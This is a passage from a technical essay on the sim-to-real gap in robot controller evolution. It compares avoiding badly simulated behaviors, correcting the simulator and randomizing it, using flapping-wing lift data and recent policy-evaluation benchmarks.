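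A simulator doesn't have to be perfect for correction to help, and sometimes changing one number is enough. Suppose the simulator assumes a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, but the real floor has 0.4. A robot that starts to slide at a speed v of 1 metre per second stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This distance is 6.4 cm in simulation and 12.7 cm in reality. One measured slide gives the right coefficient and improves the simulation of every behavior that involves slipping. A disparity model would learn from the same slide only that sliding transfers badly, and it would steer the search away from what may be a good way to move on that floor.

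So the third premise is plausible when the simulator lacks the right equation, but wrong when the equation is there and only a number in it is off. The point about cheating is also weaker than it looks. A programmer can rule out exploding robots with one line of code, but the four-legged robot's misleading gaits covered believable distances, and only tests on the real robot exposed them.

### Two ways to miss the best behavior

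Koos, Mouret and Doncieux concede in their journal paper that the method can miss the best controller in two ways. The simulator may get the best real behavior wrong, so the search never finds it. Or the controller with the highest simulated fitness may also be the best on the robot, but the method rejects it because the robot moves differently than in simulation.

An experiment with flapping wings shows how serious the first kind of miss can be. In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) used NSGA-II in a fast, simple simulator to evolve wing shapes that produced high lift with little power and torque. They then built 13 of the evolved wings and three hand-designed ones, and measured the lift of each on a rig that flapped it five times a second.

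Rosser and colleagues didn't use the transferability approach, but their measurements show which evolved wing each way of choosing would have picked:

| Choice | Wing | Simulated lift | Real lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest simulated lift | EV-M | 13.9 g | 4.4 g |
| Highest simulated lift among wings with a small mismatch | EV-G | 8.0 g | 7.2 g |
| Highest real lift | EV-C | 2.9 g | 10.1 g |

Avoiding the badly simulated wings gives 64% more real lift than trusting the simulator, and more than the best hand-designed wing, which lifted 6.4 g. But it gives 29% less lift than the best wing, EV-C. EV-C had the lowest simulated lift of all the evolved wings and a large mismatch between simulation and reality, so it would score poorly on both objectives. Rosser and colleagues think EV-C benefited from wake capture, the force a wing gains from air disturbed by its previous stroke. Their simulator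 does not model this effect.

The mismatch here is real lift minus simulated lift, divided by the highest simulated lift of any wing. It is positive for EV-C (+0.52), which produced more lift in reality than in simulation, and negative for EV-M (−0.68), which produced less. The disparity formulas do not keep the sign, so they count extra lift as a mismatch too. Ignoring extra lift would not help EV-C, because its simulated lift would still be the lowest. Adding the predicted difference to the simulated lift would help if the prediction were good, but that means correcting the simulator's score.

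The same data also suggest that a simulator's limits can be easy to learn. Rosser and colleagues rated each wing's complexity from 0 to 1, based on its length and number of segments in the simulator. All six wings rated above 0.7 produced less than half their predicted lift. The other ten came within 1 g of the prediction or exceeded it. A single threshold on complexity would have excluded the wings that the simulator overrated, though it would not have singled out EV-C.

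The second kind of miss occurs because the method compares movements instead of results. Suppose, as an invented example, that the simulated robot, using its best gait, moves at a steady pace and is 37.5, 75, 112.5 and 150 cm from its start at four successive moments. The real robot slips at first and then catches up, so at those moments it is 5, 20, 80 and 150 cm away. The real and simulated fitness are equal, but the disparity is 0.86. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would discard what may be the best gait available.

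To check whether the transferability approach has rejected a good solution, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux run the controller with the highest simulated fitness on the robot. If it does better than the controller the approach selected, the experimenters can use it instead. This takes only one robot test, or a few if the results are noisy, so it is worth doing every time.

The test can't detect the first kind of miss because the controller it runs is chosen in simulation. The wing with the highest simulated lift, EV-M, lifted 4.4 g when built. Testing only that wing would not have revealed that a far better one was at the bottom of the simulator's ranking. Finding such a wing requires testing designs that do poorly in simulation or searching on the hardware itself. Rosser and colleagues found it because they built wings over a wide range of complexity and predicted lift. Each wing took about two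 hours to assemble and cost about a dollar in materials, which made building 16 of them practical.

### Correcting or randomizing the simulator

One argument for correcting the simulator is that the correction can be reused. A better friction coefficient helps with the next task too, while a disparity model learned from walking gaits may be useless for climbing stairs. Correction can also make more behaviors available to the search, which avoidance can't do.

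The usual way to correct a simulator's errors is system identification, which estimates the simulator's unknown numbers from measurements on the real robot. It works best when the equations are right and only a few numbers are unknown. *Point Bridge* (2026), a paper on training robots in simulation, objects that it takes a lot of manual work. A worse problem is that when the equations are incomplete, the fitting procedure adjusts the wrong number. Suppose air resistance on a robot is 0.1 newtons at 1 metre per second and grows with the square of the speed. A simulator without air can match a test at 2 metres per second by adding 0.4 newtons of constant friction. That is four times the real resistance at 1 metre per second, a larger error than leaving air resistance out, and only a quarter of the real resistance at 4 metres per second.

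Domain randomization, a descendant of Jakobi's use of noise, trains a controller on many versions of the simulation with different parameter values. It has worked on much harder tasks than any in the transferability experiments. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotic hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube this way. The training program started from measured values and widened or narrowed each parameter's range depending on how well the controller performed at the ends of that range. On a cube that needed 15 face rotations, the hand succeeded in 6 of 10 trials when sensors measured the angles of the faces, and in 2 of 10 when it had to estimate them from camera images.

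Adjusting the ranges automatically helps determine how much to vary each quantity, but someone still has to decide which quantities to vary. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) makes this objection to randomization in general, since randomization requires choosing a set of possible worlds in advance. If every version of a wing simulator leaves out wake capture, varying the wing's stiffness will not add it.

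The best choice depends on what is wrong with the simulator:

- If it has the right equations and a few wrong numbers, correction should win, because a handful of measurements improves everything at once.
- If the numbers really do vary, as floor friction does from room to room, no single value is correct and randomization is the better choice.
- If it lacks some physics, such as aerodynamics, and the task can be done without relying on it, avoidance should win.
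- If the task depends on the missing physics, as with the best flapping wing, someone has to add it to the simulator or search on the hardware.

An engineer can combine these methods, for example by measuring the friction first and then avoiding whatever the simulator still gets wrong. The review of soft robots describes a project that combined two of the methods for robots made of living tissue. The researchers first discarded designs that failed when noise disturbed their control systems, then measured how the rest performed in reality and fed the results back into the simulation as constraints. As a next step, Rosser and colleagues considered either excluding the areas around badly simulated wings, with the size of each area depending on complexity, or using the measurements to update the simulator automatically.

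Some current work leaves the simulator inaccurate and corrects the controller by training it on a mixture of simulated and real examples. *Physical AI* reports one case in which this raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. The simulation didn't have to match reality exactly, but the result depended on having enough simulated data and mixing it with real data in the right proportion.

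### Simulators that report their confidence

In 2017, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis wrote that they did not expect simulators ever to be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to cross the reality gap easily. They proposed simulators that return a confidence level with each fitness value. For example, a simulator might predict that a robot will walk 120 cm, but with low confidence because the gait is very dynamic or depends heavily on floor friction. The search could then avoid such gaits without learning a disparity model for each new robot.

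They suggested two ways to obtain the confidence level. In the Monte Carlo method, the simulator runs the same behavior many times with slightly different parameters, such as the friction level, and reports the mean and the spread. A gait that covers 100, 102 and 98 cm at three friction levels gives a more trustworthy result than one that covers 160, 100 and 40 cm, though both average 100 cm. The second way is a shared online database in which users of a simulator record how its predictions compared with the behavior of their real robots.

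The Monte Carlo method needs no robot, but it measures only how sensitive a behavior is to the parameters it varies. An error shared by all the variations adds no spread to the results, so a wing simulator without wake capture could give consistent but wrong results for EV-C. The database could reveal such an error because it contains real measurements. However, as Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis note, it would need many users of the same simulator. Their robots would also have to be similar enough for one laboratory's results to apply to another's.

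Reinforcement learning, in which a controller (there called a policy) learns from rewards by trial and error, has a closely related idea. Some methods learn a model of the world from recorded data and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever that model is uncertain. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a variant close to the Monte Carlo proposal. At each step, they compare the predictions of several randomized simulators and add the disagreement to a safety cost, which must stay within a fixed limit. They leave the reward unchanged. They tested each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Their method kept within the safety limit on both, while ordinary randomization exceeded it. They concede that a policy may avoid regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, a drawback the transferability approach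 shares. Their safety guarantee also assumes that the gap between simulation and reality is bounded. Still, the method kept within the limit in a simulated race-car test where the training simulator lacked some of the test simulator's effects, so disagreement can sometimes serve as a warning even when physics is missing.

Mouret's group also tried doing all the evolution first and the robot tests afterward. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that collects good solutions of many different kinds, to generate thousands of gaits in a simulation of an intact six-legged robot. Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best option in few trials, then chose which gaits to try on the damaged robot. In about a dozen robot tests, it found gaits that performed well for every kind of damage the group tested.

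This method judges a gait by how well it works on the robot, so it doesn't reject one just because the robot moves differently than in simulation. It also misses fewer gaits that are mediocre in simulation but excellent in reality, because a large and varied collection can include some of them. The collection still leaves out any gait that the simulator rates below others of its kind. In later work, the group combined a simulated repertoire with learning and planning on the robot. The damaged robot recovered without human intervention and took its surroundings into account, whereas in the earlier experiments someone had to carry it back to its starting point.

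### Predicting which policies will transfer

Newer simulators have the same problem. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, warns that policies can still do very well in simulation just by exploiting modeling errors. Much recent work examines whether simulation can be used to predict which of several finished policies will do best on the robot, a more modest goal than finding the simulator's limits for every behavior.

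*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well simulation matches reality, including the difference between simulated and real success rates and the divergence between simulated and real movements. The second measure is similar to the disparity of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux. Later studies mostly report success rates and rankings.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five robot-arm policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and in reality. Every policy did better in simulation, but the ranking by success was the same in both. Two rankings of five policies would match by chance once in 120 times. The order of the top two on the real robot is uncertain, though, because they succeeded 29 and 24 times out of 45, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30).

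*Splat2Act* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tested two policies, each in 12 simulated trials and 36 real ones. The first succeeded in 66.7% of simulated trials and 63.9% of real ones, and the second in 50.0% and 58.3%. The first policy did better in both settings, but on the real robot it led by only two successes out of 36 trials. The second policy did better in reality than in simulation, and the paper notes that real contact was more forgiving because the gripper bends and its rubber fingertips grip better than the simulated ones. An avoidance method that penalizes any mismatch between simulation and reality would penalize the second policy for this improvement.

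*SimFoundry* (2026) is broader, covering seven tasks and five types of policy. The average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.911. When the simulator ranked two policies in the wrong order, their real success rates usually differed little. The average ranking error, measured in real success rate, was 0.018, or about two percentage points.

These are good results, but a simulator that ranks five finished policies correctly could still mislead a search that optimizes against it, because the search favors any controller whose simulated score is inflated by an error. The learned policies in *SO-101 Bench* were trained on simulated demonstrations, not found by this kind of search. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by improving its simulated score. It therefore evaluates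 each task in many automatically generated scenes, which makes it harder for a policy to overfit to the score.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) comes closest to the original idea of using a few robot tests to learn how wrong a simulator is. Its method, SureSim, runs a policy many times in simulation and a few times in matched pairs of real and simulated trials, then uses the pairs to correct the simulated average. In a simplified example, a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 40 matched pairs, it succeeds 75% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. The simulator therefore overestimates success by 15 points, and the corrected estimate is 55%.

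SureSim corrects the average score of one policy, so it needs no behavioral features and doesn't have to predict which individual movements will fail. It reduces the number of real trials needed for similar precision by 20–25%.
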